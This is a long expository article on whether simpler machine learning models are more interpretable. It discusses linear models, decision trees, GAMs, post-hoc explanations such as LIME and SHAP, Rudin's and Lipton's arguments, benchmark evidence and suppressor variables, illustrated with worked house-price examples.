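# Are simpler models more interpretable? What makes a machine learning model understandable to the people who work with it

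## What interpretability means and how simplicity came to stand for it

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand a machine learning model well enough for their purpose. A model is a formula or procedure that a computer fits to past examples and then applies to new cases. It takes in features (input variables, such as a home's floor area) and outputs a prediction (such as the home's price). Researchers have proposed several formal definitions of interpretability but have not settled on one, and they also use near-synonyms such as explainability, comprehensibility and transparency. In *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach prefer "intelligibility", a word from human-computer interaction, because it emphasizes the particular people who need to understand a system.

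One reason to want such understanding is that a model can predict well for a bad reason. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach retell a case from the 1990s in which researchers tested models that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk. One model was a set of readable rules, and the researchers noticed that it assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where they did well, and the data recorded only the good outcomes. The researchers might have missed the error in a less readable model.

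The model in that story was simple, and people could read it. It is easy to assume from this that models are readable because they are simple. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) describes this assumption as the conventional wisdom of the field, which holds that rule sets are easier to interpret than other models and that short rule sets are easier to interpret than long ones.

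### Four readable models of a home's price

Suppose an estate agent wants to predict home prices from two features, floor area in square meters and building age in years. One of the homes is 80 square meters and 20 years old. All the figures are invented.

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

price = 50,000 + 3,000 × area − 1,000 × age

For the agent's home, that comes to 50,000 + 240,000 − 20,000, or 270,000. Each weight can be interpreted on its own. For example, another square meter adds 3,000 to the total, whatever the age of the building.

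A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests. The tree might first test whether a home's area is under 70 square meters. If it is, the tree tests the home's age and predicts 240,000 for homes up to 30 years old and 190,000 for older ones. If not, the tree tests area again and predicts 290,000 for homes under 120 square meters and 420,000 for the rest. It predicts 290,000 for the agent's home without testing its age. Each test or final prediction is a node, and the tree's depth is the number of tests on its longest path, here two.

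A rule list is a sequence of if-then rules in a fixed order, and the first rule that fits decides the prediction:

- if the area is 120 or more, predict 420,000;
- otherwise, if the area is 70 or more and the age is under 10, predict 320,000;
- otherwise, if the area is 70 or more, predict 280,000;
- otherwise, predict 210,000.

The home falls under the third rule.

A generalized additive model, or GAM, keeps the adding-up of the linear model but puts a curve in place of each weight:

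price = 260,000 + f(area) + g(age)

The curve f might climb steeply up to 100 square meters and then flatten. The curve g might fall for forty years and then rise again, as buildings start to count as period homes. A reader reads the home's contribution off each plot, say +25,000 for area and −10,000 for age, and arrives at 275,000. Each curve can take almost any shape, but in the basic form it depends on only one feature, so a reader can study each plot by itself.

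Researchers call all four glassbox models, because a person can read directly how the inputs lead to the output.

### Forests and networks

Nothing in a random forest is secret either. Breiman (2001), in the essay *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, describes growing 50 or 100 trees on altered versions of the same data, considering only a few randomly chosen features at each split, and letting the trees vote. To predict a quantity such as a price, the forest averages the trees' predictions. Anyone could read one of these trees, but the price of the agent's home would now be the average of a hundred paths through a hundred different trees, and no short statement about square meters sums that up. Breiman thought the gain in accuracy was worth the loss in interpretability. On a standard test of recognizing letters, a single tree got 12.4% of cases wrong and a forest 3.4%, though on a diabetes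 data set the forest barely helped, with 24.2% wrong against the single tree's 25.3%.

A neural network passes the features through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a non-linear function to the result. Even a network with two inputs and one layer of ten units has 41 adjustable numbers, and the weight on floor area in one unit means little to a reader who does not know what the other nine units do with it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" both for functions too complicated for anyone to comprehend and for functions that a company keeps secret. Forests and networks are black boxes even when they are not secret, because someone with the whole model could do every step of the arithmetic and still not understand it.

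### Explanations produced after training

People who want the accuracy of such a model often want an explanation of it too. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's predictions that a separate method produces after training. It may be local, covering one prediction (why did this home come out at 270,000?), or global, describing how the model behaves across the data as a whole. Global explanations include rankings of the features by overall influence and surrogates, which *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020) describes as readable models that copy the behavior of unreadable ones. A short linear formula explains both single predictions and the model's overall behavior, but local and global explanations of a complex model can differ, because a feature that decides one prediction may hardly matter over the whole data set.

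In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), a local method based on the idea that a model too complex to describe as a whole may behave almost like a linear model near a single case. To explain how a program classified a document, LIME makes many variants of the document by deleting words at random, runs the program on each, and fits a linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the variants closest to the original. The linear model can use only a limited number of words, and those words and their weights are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a program that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation for one post picked out "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the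 training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

SHAP, or Shapley additive explanations, divides the credit for a prediction among the features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the arithmetic from game theory, where Shapley values divide a payout among players who earned it together. Suppose a forest's average prediction is 260,000 and its prediction for the agent's home is 270,000. Given only the home's area, the expected prediction is 290,000; given only its age, it is 250,000. If area comes first, its credit is +30,000, and age then accounts for −20,000. If age comes first, its credit is −10,000, and area then accounts for +20,000. SHAP averages over the possible orders, which gives +25,000 for area and −15,000 for age. These add up to the 10,000 difference between the average prediction and the prediction for this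 home. With many features there are too many orders to compute, so software approximates the average. For a linear model with independent features, each feature's credit is its weight times the difference between the home's value and the average value.

Both methods take the readability of simple models as given. "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself", Lundberg and Lee write, and they add that it is easy to understand. In LIME the same assumption is part of the formula. The method picks the explanation g that minimizes

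L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where L measures how badly g matches the original model f near the case in question (π defines "near"), and Ω measures the complexity of g. Ribeiro and colleagues introduce Ω as complexity "as opposed to interpretability", and suggest tree depth or the number of non-zero weights. They did know that readers differ. The cap on words could, they note, be as large as the user can handle. In their experiments it is a constant.

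### Counting instead of asking

Complexity proxies are counts used to judge how interpretable a model is without testing it with people. For a linear model, the usual proxy is sparsity, measured by the number of non-zero weights, since a feature with a weight of zero drops out of the formula. For a tree, it is the depth or the number of nodes or splits, and for a rule list, it is the number of rules.

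Researchers have treated simplicity as a stand-in for interpretability since the beginnings of rule learning, according to Fürnkranz and colleagues. Ryszard Michalski held in 1983 that it was crucial for learned descriptions to be comprehensible, but they report that later researchers rarely did more about it than keep their models simple. Quinlan, in *Simplifying Decision Trees*, warned in the same decade that excessive complexity could leave a tree incomprehensible to experts. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, fitted linear models under a limit on the total size of the weights. The limit tends to push some weights to exactly zero "and hence gives interpretable models", an inference that rests on the zero weights and makes no reference to a reader. Fürnkranz and colleagues quote Michael Pazzani's complaint, from 2000, that no study had yet shown that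 people find smaller models more comprehensible.

Designers of learning programs had to favor small models anyway, because a model with too many parts fits chance patterns in its training data and then does badly on new cases, so comprehensibility seemed to require no extra work.

The practical attraction of a proxy is that a computer can work it out and then search for models that do well on it. In its simplest form the search is for the model that minimizes

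prediction error + λ × model size

where λ (lambda) is a number that the modeler chooses. Take three candidate models of house prices, with invented errors:

| Features used | Prediction error | Total at λ = 0.1 | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 40.2 | 42 | 48 |
| 5 | 31 | 31.5 | 36 | 51 |
| 12 | 29 | 30.2 | 41 | 77 |

The largest model is best at λ = 0.1, the one with five features at λ = 1, and the smallest at λ = 4. λ is how much more error someone would accept to remove one feature, so it can't be determined from the data on house prices, as the errors can. It presumably depends on who has to read the model and what for.

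In *The Price of Interpretability*, Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019) limit a model's size instead of penalizing it, and find the model with the least error within that limit. Solving this for every limit shows how much accuracy is lost with each reduction in size, which is the "price" in the title. They also give a reason why size might track understanding. People read a linear model one coefficient at a time and a tree one node at a time from the root, so the number of coefficients or nodes is roughly the number of steps it takes to read the model.

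Some research would be hard to do without proxies. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 data sets, which took more than 700,000 training runs. Recruiting people to judge that many models would be impractical. Billa and colleagues acknowledge that many aspects of interpretability depend on human judgment, and say they use sparsity and tree size to keep a comparison on this scale consistent. But these counts can't be converted from one type of model to another. It is unclear, for example, whether a tree with five splits is simpler than a formula with five weights. The study does not try to rank methods by interpretability across types.

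### The chart that ranks types of model

Other researchers have ranked models less cautiously, usually in a chart with accuracy on the vertical axis and explainability on the horizontal axis. Deep neural networks are at the top left, as accurate but opaque, and decision trees or linear models are at the bottom right. The best-known version comes from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which used it to launch a program on explainable AI. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the slides Gunning (2016) showed to prospective applicants, the horizontal axis is labeled "Explainability (notional)".

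The qualification was accurate. Rudin points out that the chart has no data behind it and no units on either axis. She also disputes the slope, arguing that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features. In her own work on failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Her argument concerns the vertical axis, accuracy, for which there are at least measurements, including Breiman's error rates. The horizontal axis, interpretability, has weaker support. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and forests an F, but these were his own grades. To illustrate the A+, he described showing a tree on an overhead projector during a talk to Colorado judges about delays in criminal cases. One of its splits singled out District N as slow, and on the way out he heard one judge tell another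 that he had known as much. The story does show a lay audience getting something out of a model, though by Breiman's own account the tree was large.

In *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!* (2022), Herm, Heinrich and colleagues gathered the published versions of the ranking and found them much alike. The usual order, from least to most explainable, is deep networks, ensembles such as random forests, support vector machines (which separate classes with a boundary drawn as far as possible from the nearest examples), decision trees and linear regression. Herm and colleagues call these rankings "subjective classifications", and their own test with users did not reproduce the smooth curve. Gunning, who had presented the chart for DARPA, had by then reprinted it with Aha in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, again as "notional". A page later,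 they write that measuring explainability automatically would be convenient, but that the real test, which the chart lacked, is how much explanations help human users.

### Three different claims

Someone who calls simple models interpretable may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one of them can leave the others untouched.

The claim that simpler models are more interpretable may be about simulation, meaning that a person can more easily work out what a smaller model will predict for a given input. Rudin's psychological argument for this is that people can handle only seven items at once, give or take two. Simulatability is one of the kinds of transparency that Zachary Lipton distinguished in an influential analysis. Researchers can test it fairly easily by giving people the model and a home's details, then checking whether they arrive at the price the model predicts.

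The claim that simpler models are more interpretable may be about types of model, with linear models, trees and rules being interpretable because of their form. Size should then not matter, but few people hold this view without a limit on size. Molnar and colleagues list these types as interpretable and add that a linear model with hundreds of features, or a deep tree, no longer is. A GAM, by contrast, can be large by any count, because storing a curve may take hundreds of numbers, and still fit on a few plots. Interpretability also depends on the audience. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that machine learning specialists may be able to read a small Bayesian network (a diagram of variables linked by probabilities), while lay people would be more comfortable with a few weighted features.

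Or it may be a claim about results, that people make better decisions with an interpretable model. This claim is why the subject matters in hospitals and courts, and Rudin supports it with cases. COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, does not take into account how serious the current crime is. Rudin writes that many judges may not know this, and that they could see it for themselves if the model were transparent. The asthma rule is a similar case. But someone who can reproduce a model's output may still not know when to overrule it. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach describe an experiment of their own in which lay participants priced apartments with a model's help. Those who saw a two-feature model with its weights displayed were the best at guessing what it would predict, but displaying the weights also made participants worse at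 noticing when the model had made a large mistake.

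## Arguments for and against treating simple models as interpretable

Displaying a model's weights did not help people catch bad apartment prices, but Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks the usual alternative, adding post-hoc explanations to a black box, is worse. She wants organizations to use glassbox models instead for high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail or medical treatment. She argues that post-hoc explanations can misstate what a black box does, and that few decisions require a black box because a much simpler model often predicts about as well.

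### Explanations that do not match the model

An explanation that agreed with a black box in every case could replace it, so an explanation used alongside a black box must differ from it in some cases. Rudin considers an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time. It is wrong in one case out of ten, and a judge deciding a single defendant's case cannot tell whether it is wrong in that one.

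An explanation can also match a model's predictions while misstating how the model makes them. ProPublica, a news organization, investigated the COMPAS score by fitting a linear model to it. The linear model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and ProPublica alleged that COMPAS did too. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not use race. Race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, and COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so a linear model that fits age poorly could use race to make up some of the difference. She prefers to call such models "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

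This argument shows that an explanation must leave something out, but not that the omission always matters. A summary that fails in one case out of ten may be good enough for a developer looking for gross errors, such as the newsgroup program's reliance on the word "Posting", but it is a poor basis for telling a particular defendant why their score was high.

Rudin's alternative to COMPAS has three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three priors. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, its rates of true and false positives are similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors that staff have to enter by hand. If each entry had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of the forms would contain a mistake. Rudin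 notes that COMPAS might be readable if its owner published it, so the comparison reflects secrecy as much as complexity.

She proposes barring organizations from using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require them to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

### Why a simple model may be among the accurate ones

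Rudin argues that it should often be possible for a few rules to predict as well as a model with many factors, as three rules did here against 130 factors. Her argument starts from Breiman's observation that a data set often allows many different models with about the same error. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film that shows four views of the same murder.

Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr developed the argument formally in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019). Take a large class of complex models, and let f* be the most accurate of them. The Rashomon set contains every model f in the class for which

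loss(f) ≤ loss(f*) + ε

where loss measures prediction error and ε is the extra error that someone is willing to accept. Now assume that simple models lie scattered all through the class, so that every complex model has a simple one within a distance δ, meaning that the two make similar predictions. If the Rashomon set is roomy enough to hold a whole ball of radius δ, then the simple model closest to the center of the ball is also in the set. It is simple, and its error is within ε of the best. If several separate balls fit into the set, there are at least as many accurate simple models.

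The argument depends on a large Rashomon set, and Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, trace large sets to noise. Two 20-year-old homes of 80 square meters may sell for 255,000 and 290,000, and no model that uses only area and age can predict both prices correctly. Such noise makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample to the next, so complex models overfit more easily. The modeler notices the poor results on new cases and moves to a simpler class, where a larger share of the models perform about equally well. Image recognition lacks this noise, because a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, accepts that very complex networks dominate such problems.

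Rudin and Zhong's main example comes from a contest run by FICO, the US credit-scoring company. Contestants had to predict which borrowers would default, using a black box, and then explain the black box. An additive model, readable from the start, won one of the prizes. Rudin and colleagues later compared several models on the same data:

| Model | Accuracy on test data |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% |
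| Boosted trees (many small trees, each correcting the ones before) | 72.3% |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% |
| Logistic regression (a linear model that outputs a probability) | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% |
| Sparse GAM with 11 features | 72.3% |
| One tree with seven leaves | about 72% |

The forest aside, these differences are no larger than the variation of about two percentage points between test samples.

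The mathematics concerns simple classes of function and does not involve human understanding. Even if an accurate simple model exists, Rudin has to assume that people understand it better before she can call it interpretable, and that assumption is the point in dispute. Her better reply is that a large Rashomon set gives people a choice of models. One algorithm found the 1,365 best sparse trees for predicting rearrest from the COMPAS data, and an interactive tool lets experts browse them and pick one that fits what they know. But someone still has to find out which model suits which reader. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) treats this as an open question for GAMs that predict equally well but look different when plotted.

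### How much accuracy simple models lose

The theory predicts that simple models will often be competitive, and some older evidence supports this. According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), the statistician David Hand showed more than fifteen years earlier that simple models often reach over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of data sets.

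In recent benchmarks, the simplest models do worse. In *TabArena* (2025), an ongoing competition between methods for data in tables, the best entry had a rating of 1569 on the Elo scale, which comes from chess, and the best linear model had 919. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report on one of the competing models, explains that a gap of 400 points means ten wins for every loss. With a gap of 650, the better method should win about 98% of the time. In the same benchmark, switching from the best linear entry to the best method for each data set would reduce the error by 30.6% on average. If the estate agent's linear model were typically wrong by 40,000, a reduction of that size would bring the error down to about 28,000.

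The competition covers 51 data sets, and *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports that foundation models, networks trained in advance on many other tables, now hold leading places. In one of the November 2026 rankings in *TabAbax* (2026), the best linear entry scored 988, just below an untuned random forest. Their average ranks were almost the same, about 80th, but the linear model did much better on an average that gives more weight to a method's best placings, at 53 against 73. It must have done comparatively well on a few of the data sets, as one would expect if the performance lost by using a simple model varies a lot from problem to problem.

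Rudin can answer this evidence because she does not defend linear models in general. In her 2025 essay, she calls them too simple. A linear model has to make risk rise or fall steadily with age, and she knows of no problem in health care or criminal justice where that is appropriate. She uses "simple" to mean a model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, including GAMs and trees that a computer has optimized as a whole. Breiman's trees came from a 1984 algorithm that picked one split at a time. She thinks he saw a conflict between accuracy and simplicity partly because he had only linear models and these trees to compare with forests.

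The choice of simple model makes a large difference to performance. *XNNTab* (2025) compares methods on seven data sets by macro F1, a score that counts every class equally and has a maximum of 1. On one data set, logistic regression scored 0.701, almost as high as boosted trees at 0.716. On another, logistic regression scored only 0.358 and boosted trees 0.974, but a single decision tree, also a simple model, scored 0.932.

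There is much more evidence about GAMs. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers that had tried both GAMs and neural networks, on a total of 430 data sets, and found no consistent winner. The original researchers preferred the network on 27% of the data sets and the GAM on 19%, with a tie on 9% and no clear verdict on the rest. Networks tended to do better with more data and more features, though their advantage shrank over the years. Most of the networks were small. Of the papers that gave the number of hidden layers, 70% had used just one. The typical data set had 1,400 cases and seven features. The review therefore supports GAMs against the networks that applied scientists were using up to 2024, but it is little guide to how GAMs compare with the foundation models of 2026.

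Simplifying a GAM may also reduce its accuracy very little. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, restricted every pairwise term in a GAM to one smooth hill or dip, and on six data sets got accuracy comparable to that of standard GAMs. Billa and colleagues found a clear ranking of interpretable methods for predicting quantities, with two at the top: explainable boosting machines, which are GAMs with curves built from many small trees, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. They found no stable ranking for sorting cases into classes. The methods that did the most to keep their models small took much longer to train.

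Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex networks had made no progress on many noisy problems "because they can't". The newer rankings make that hard to accept for tabular data in general, but they average over noisy and less noisy data, so they don't test her theory directly. Her weaker proposal, that an organization can fit both kinds of model and compare them, looks better supported. The comparison would show how much accuracy the simpler model loses, which could be nothing or enough to be ruinous.

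### What readers found in the pneumonia models

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s pneumonia project that is the standard example of why readable models are useful. The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one data set, a network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so it ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect model. The researchers nevertheless chose logistic regression and decided not to use the networks in any clinical trial.

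They did so because of the asthma rule, which a separate rule-learning program had found in the data. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the intensive care that had made them look safe.

The network had surely learned the same pattern, and the researchers knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining the network without asthmatic patients. But they were wary of the network because they could not tell what other patterns it had learned. Pregnant patients might also have received aggressive treatment, for instance, which could have led the network to count pregnancy as protective. Logistic regression had the asthma problem too, but anyone could see the weight on asthma and set it to zero or make it positive.

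Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the data sets, which described 14,199 patients by 46 features. They fitted a GAM with extra terms for pairs of features, each of which a reader can view as a heat map. It reached an AUC of 0.857, against 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, but a doctor could delete that term or redraw it. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, a suspicious result that probably arose because such patients get care sooner. A later account, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that nobody had noticed those patterns in the 1990s because the rule-learning program had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease.

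This is good evidence for models that people can read but rather weak evidence for small models, because the GAM had 56 terms and readers found more problems in it than in the rules. The story also lacks a comparison with a post-hoc explanation of the network, which might have shown asthma lowering the risk too, although Rudin would answer that nobody could have trusted such an explanation to show everything. The GAM's good result does not prove that readability came without a loss of accuracy. On the data that Caruana and colleagues reused, the original network had outperformed logistic regression by only about 0.02, and they did not report a GAM for the data where the gap had been 0.09.

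### Lipton's three senses of transparency

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton objects to calling a type of model interpretable without saying in what sense. He distinguishes three things that people mean when they call a model transparent.

Simulatability applies to the model as a whole and requires that a person be able to work through it to the prediction in a reasonable time. Lipton notes that this could refer to the size of the model or to the work needed for one prediction, and the two can differ greatly. A full decision tree of depth ten contains 1,023 tests, but the prediction for any one home uses only ten of them.

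A model is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. For example, a decision tree might test whether a patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150.

Algorithmic transparency is about training. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will reach a unique solution, even on unseen data, but they have no such guarantee for deep networks.

A model can have one of these properties and lack another, as a few examples show:

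| Model | Can a person simulate it? | Do its parts have a meaning? | Do people understand its training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, two plain features | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linear, thousands of plain features | No | Yes | Yes |
| Linear, a few heavily engineered features | Yes | No | Yes |
| Deep network on raw data | No | The inputs only | No |

Lipton concludes that linear models, rule systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable. He grants that people may disagree about what counts as a reasonable time to work through a model, but a deep enough tree or an unwieldy enough rule list will exceed anyone's patience. A compact neural network could be more transparent than such a tree or list. Besides their pneumonia model, Caruana and colleagues built one with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to the hospital within 30 days. No doctor could hold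 all of it in mind, but the terms that mattered most for a given patient, such as 19 hospital stays in the past year, were easy to follow.

Engineered features, the third row of the table, are a problem for the view that simple formulas are interpretable. An engineered feature is one that an analyst calculates from the raw data to make prediction easier. Suppose the estate agent replaces floor area with the logarithm of the home's area divided by the average area of the twenty nearest sales, adjusted for the season. The formula has the same number of terms, and the new feature still has a single weight, but a buyer would struggle to understand what it means. Lipton argues that linear models often need such features to compete with deep networks, which take in raw or lightly processed data. The analyst then keeps a training procedure that people understand but gives up meaningful features.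 Even with plain features, a weight can change sign when other features enter the model. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age and infancy.

GAMs can have a similar problem. Koike says the pairwise plots in widely used GAMs are often too jagged for practitioners to interpret or check against what they know, even though these models count as glassbox.

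Huber, Kovalerchuk and Recaido (2023), in *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates*, object to adding unlike quantities at all. They imagine a diagnosis that depends on 5 × blood pressure + 3 × body temperature + 7 × body mass index. Anyone can calculate the total, but it has no physical meaning, and they ask how many doctors would risk a life on it. But Rudin points out that physicians have designed hundreds of scoring systems that add up points for unlike items, and that these systems are used throughout medicine. Doctors seem able to work with a sum that has no physical meaning, at least when the points are small whole numbers and someone has matched each total to a risk.

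Rudin could accept most of Lipton's argument. She limits her claim about accuracy to data with "meaningful features". In her work on the New York power grid, the most accurate models used a few such features, which her team had developed by repeatedly working with the data. She defines an interpretable model as one whose designer has restricted its form, either to make it useful to someone or to make it fit what people know about how the domain works, whatever its type or size. She writes that sparsity is often a useful measure for tabular data, but not in other domains.

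This definition is wide enough to include a large network that Rudin and her colleagues built to identify birds in photographs. A short list of pixels would explain nothing about such a photograph, so the network compares parts of it with parts of training pictures, such as the typical head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow, and adds up the similarities to decide on the species. Rudin counts it as interpretable because those comparisons are the actual steps in its calculation. It was roughly as accurate as the ordinary networks it was built from.

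Rudin and Lipton still disagree about post-hoc explanations. Lipton thinks they can be useful without revealing how a model works, much as a doctor may justify a treatment by pointing to similar patients. But he warns that developers may optimize them to sound plausible. He also worries about giving up predictive power just to win doctors' trust when better predictions would help patients more. Whether that worry applies depends on the accuracy gap between simple and complex models, which the benchmarks measure.

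### What a readable formula leaves unexplained

A year later, Lipton (2017) raised a different problem in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, which asks whether a linear model is interpretable. His answer depends on the sense of the word. A linear model is interpretable in the sense of being simple, but "decidedly not" in the sense of explaining what in the world its predictions depend on. Linear models cannot tell an essential correlation from a spurious one any better than neural networks can, and he thinks people wrongly blame the opacity of networks for a weakness that all such models share. Human decision-makers are nearly the reverse. Nobody can write down the calculation in a loan officer's head, but the officer knows what a loan is and can say why a missed payment matters.

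In the agent's linear model of house prices, each year of age lowers the predicted price by 1,000. A reader can see this but can't tell from the model whether old houses are worth less because they wear out, stand in poorer districts, or were built with smaller rooms. An owner would need to know the reason to judge whether a renovation would pay for itself.

The existence of many equally good models makes this problem worse. Rudin and colleagues measured how much each model of the FICO data relied on a given feature by scrambling the feature's values and measuring the rise in error. Scrambling the share of available credit that borrowers had used raised the error of logistic regression by 23%, but made no difference to the additive risk model, which was about as accurate. Someone who read only one of the two models would get the wrong idea about what matters in lending generally. *How Interpretable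 and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) reports the same problem within a single type of model, since different programs for fitting GAMs can produce contradictory curves with equal accuracy. It also reports that GAMs with very few features can miss patterns in the data and treat rare groups unfairly, so using fewer features does not always make a model safer to read.

Rudin replies that by understanding a model she means understanding how it works, which is a separate question from how the world works. Some predictions don't rest on causes. Courts use past crimes to predict future ones, for example, and a model that does so can be readable even though the past crimes do not cause the later ones. Where causes matter, she would look for them by other means, such as matching people who are almost identical except for the factor of interest and comparing their outcomes.

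That answer is fair if interpretability only means being able to follow the calculation, but it is less satisfying if the purpose is to make better decisions. The asthma rule was easy to read, yet it was dangerous because of how hospitals treated asthmatic patients, which the rule didn't show. Reading the rule helped because the readers knew some medicine. Caruana and colleagues say that their model is not causal and that experts have to infer the reasons behind it.

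### When the more complicated model is easier to understand

The statistician Andrew Gelman wrote that in social and environmental science, a more complicated model can be more interpretable because it adjusts for more factors. He finds political polling results, for example, easier to interpret if the model takes respondents' education into account. He was responding to a summary of a talk by Rudin, which said that simpler, interpretable models would be better, and he wondered whether to distinguish "simpler" from "interpretable".

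Suppose, for example, that graduates make up 40% of voters but 60% of the people who answer a poll, and that a candidate has the support of 60% of graduates and 40% of everyone else. The simplest model averages all the answers, which gives 52%. A model that adjusts for education weights each group by its true share of the electorate, which gives 48%. The adjusted figure takes more arithmetic, but it estimates the candidate's support among voters, a quantity people want to know. The 52% mixes people's opinions with differences in who answered the poll, and a pollster would have trouble explaining it to anyone who knew that graduates answer more often. Gelman added that being able to write such a simple model on an index card would be no real advantage.

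One objection is that Gelman means something else by "interpretable", since pollsters want to interpret an estimate of public opinion, while a judge wants to know how a score was produced. But a more complex predictive model can also be easier to understand. An estate agent who knows that location drives prices may be baffled by a formula that leaves it out, because the formula gives the same price to homes that any local would price differently. Adding a term for the district makes the formula longer but its predictions easier to understand. Someone who knew nothing about the town might still find the shorter formula easier.

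Rudin readily agreed, replying that her definition was "totally domain dependent". The talk was about sparse models because she finds them useful in medicine, criminal justice and energy. Letting the definition vary by domain makes her position easier to defend, but it also means that a small number of rules or weights doesn't prove that a model is interpretable in a new field. Someone has to check whether the people who work there understand the smaller model better.

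## Mathematical analyses of linear models and decision trees

Even a linear formula with two features can mislead someone who reads meaning into its weights. A decision tree can mislead by listing conditions that made no difference to the prediction. Mathematicians and computer scientists have worked out when these problems occur and which questions about a simple model a computer can answer quickly.

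### Suppressor variables

Suppose the estate agent no longer knows the area or age of any home. The agent has only a surveyor's valuation, x1, and the amount by which that surveyor overvalues homes, x2. The valuation is the true price s plus the surveyor's error n, and y is the price to predict:

x1 = s + n

x2 = n

y = s

The agency picks surveyors at random, so n has nothing to do with s. Here are four invented homes, in thousands:

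| Home | Price (y) | Valuation (x1) | Surveyor's error (x2) | x1 − x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 220 | 20 | 200 |
| B | 200 | 180 | −20 | 200 |
| C | 300 | 320 | 20 | 300 |
| D | 300 | 280 | −20 | 300 |

The best model, y = x1 − x2, predicts the sale price exactly by subtracting the surveyor's error (x2) from the valuation (x1). The two weights are equal in size, but the surveyor's error is useless as a predictor by itself, because homes sell for 250,000 on average whether the surveyor overvalues or undervalues them. It helps only by correcting the valuation. Dropping it to make the model sparser would leave a one-feature formula that is wrong by about 17,000 on average.

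Statisticians call a feature like x2 a suppressor variable. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014), by Stefan Haufe and colleagues, uses small examples of this kind to show how badly the weights of a linear model can mislead. Brain researchers often fit such models to signals from many places in the brain and map the weights. A surgeon deciding where to remove tissue needs to know where a mental function originates, but a large weight may only mark a place whose signal helps cancel noise from elsewhere.

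The suppressor can even have the largest weight in the model. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyzed a problem with two classes, in which only x1 differs between the classes but both features contain noise. The weights of the best possible classifier have the ratio

w2 / w1 = −c × (s1 / s2)

where s1 and s2 measure how much noise each feature contains and c is the correlation between the two noises. If x1 is three times as noisy as x2 and the correlation is 0.8, the irrelevant feature gets 2.4 times the weight of the relevant one. Ranking features by weight and keeping the top one would then keep the wrong feature.

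Post-hoc methods mostly have the same problem. SHAP in its usual form treats the features as independent. The prediction for home A is 50,000 below average, of which SHAP attributes 30,000 to the valuation and 20,000 to the surveyor's error. Wilming and colleagues proved that suppressors also get credit from LIME, permutation importance (which shuffles a feature's values and measures the rise in error) and counterfactual explanations (which look for the smallest change that would alter the prediction).

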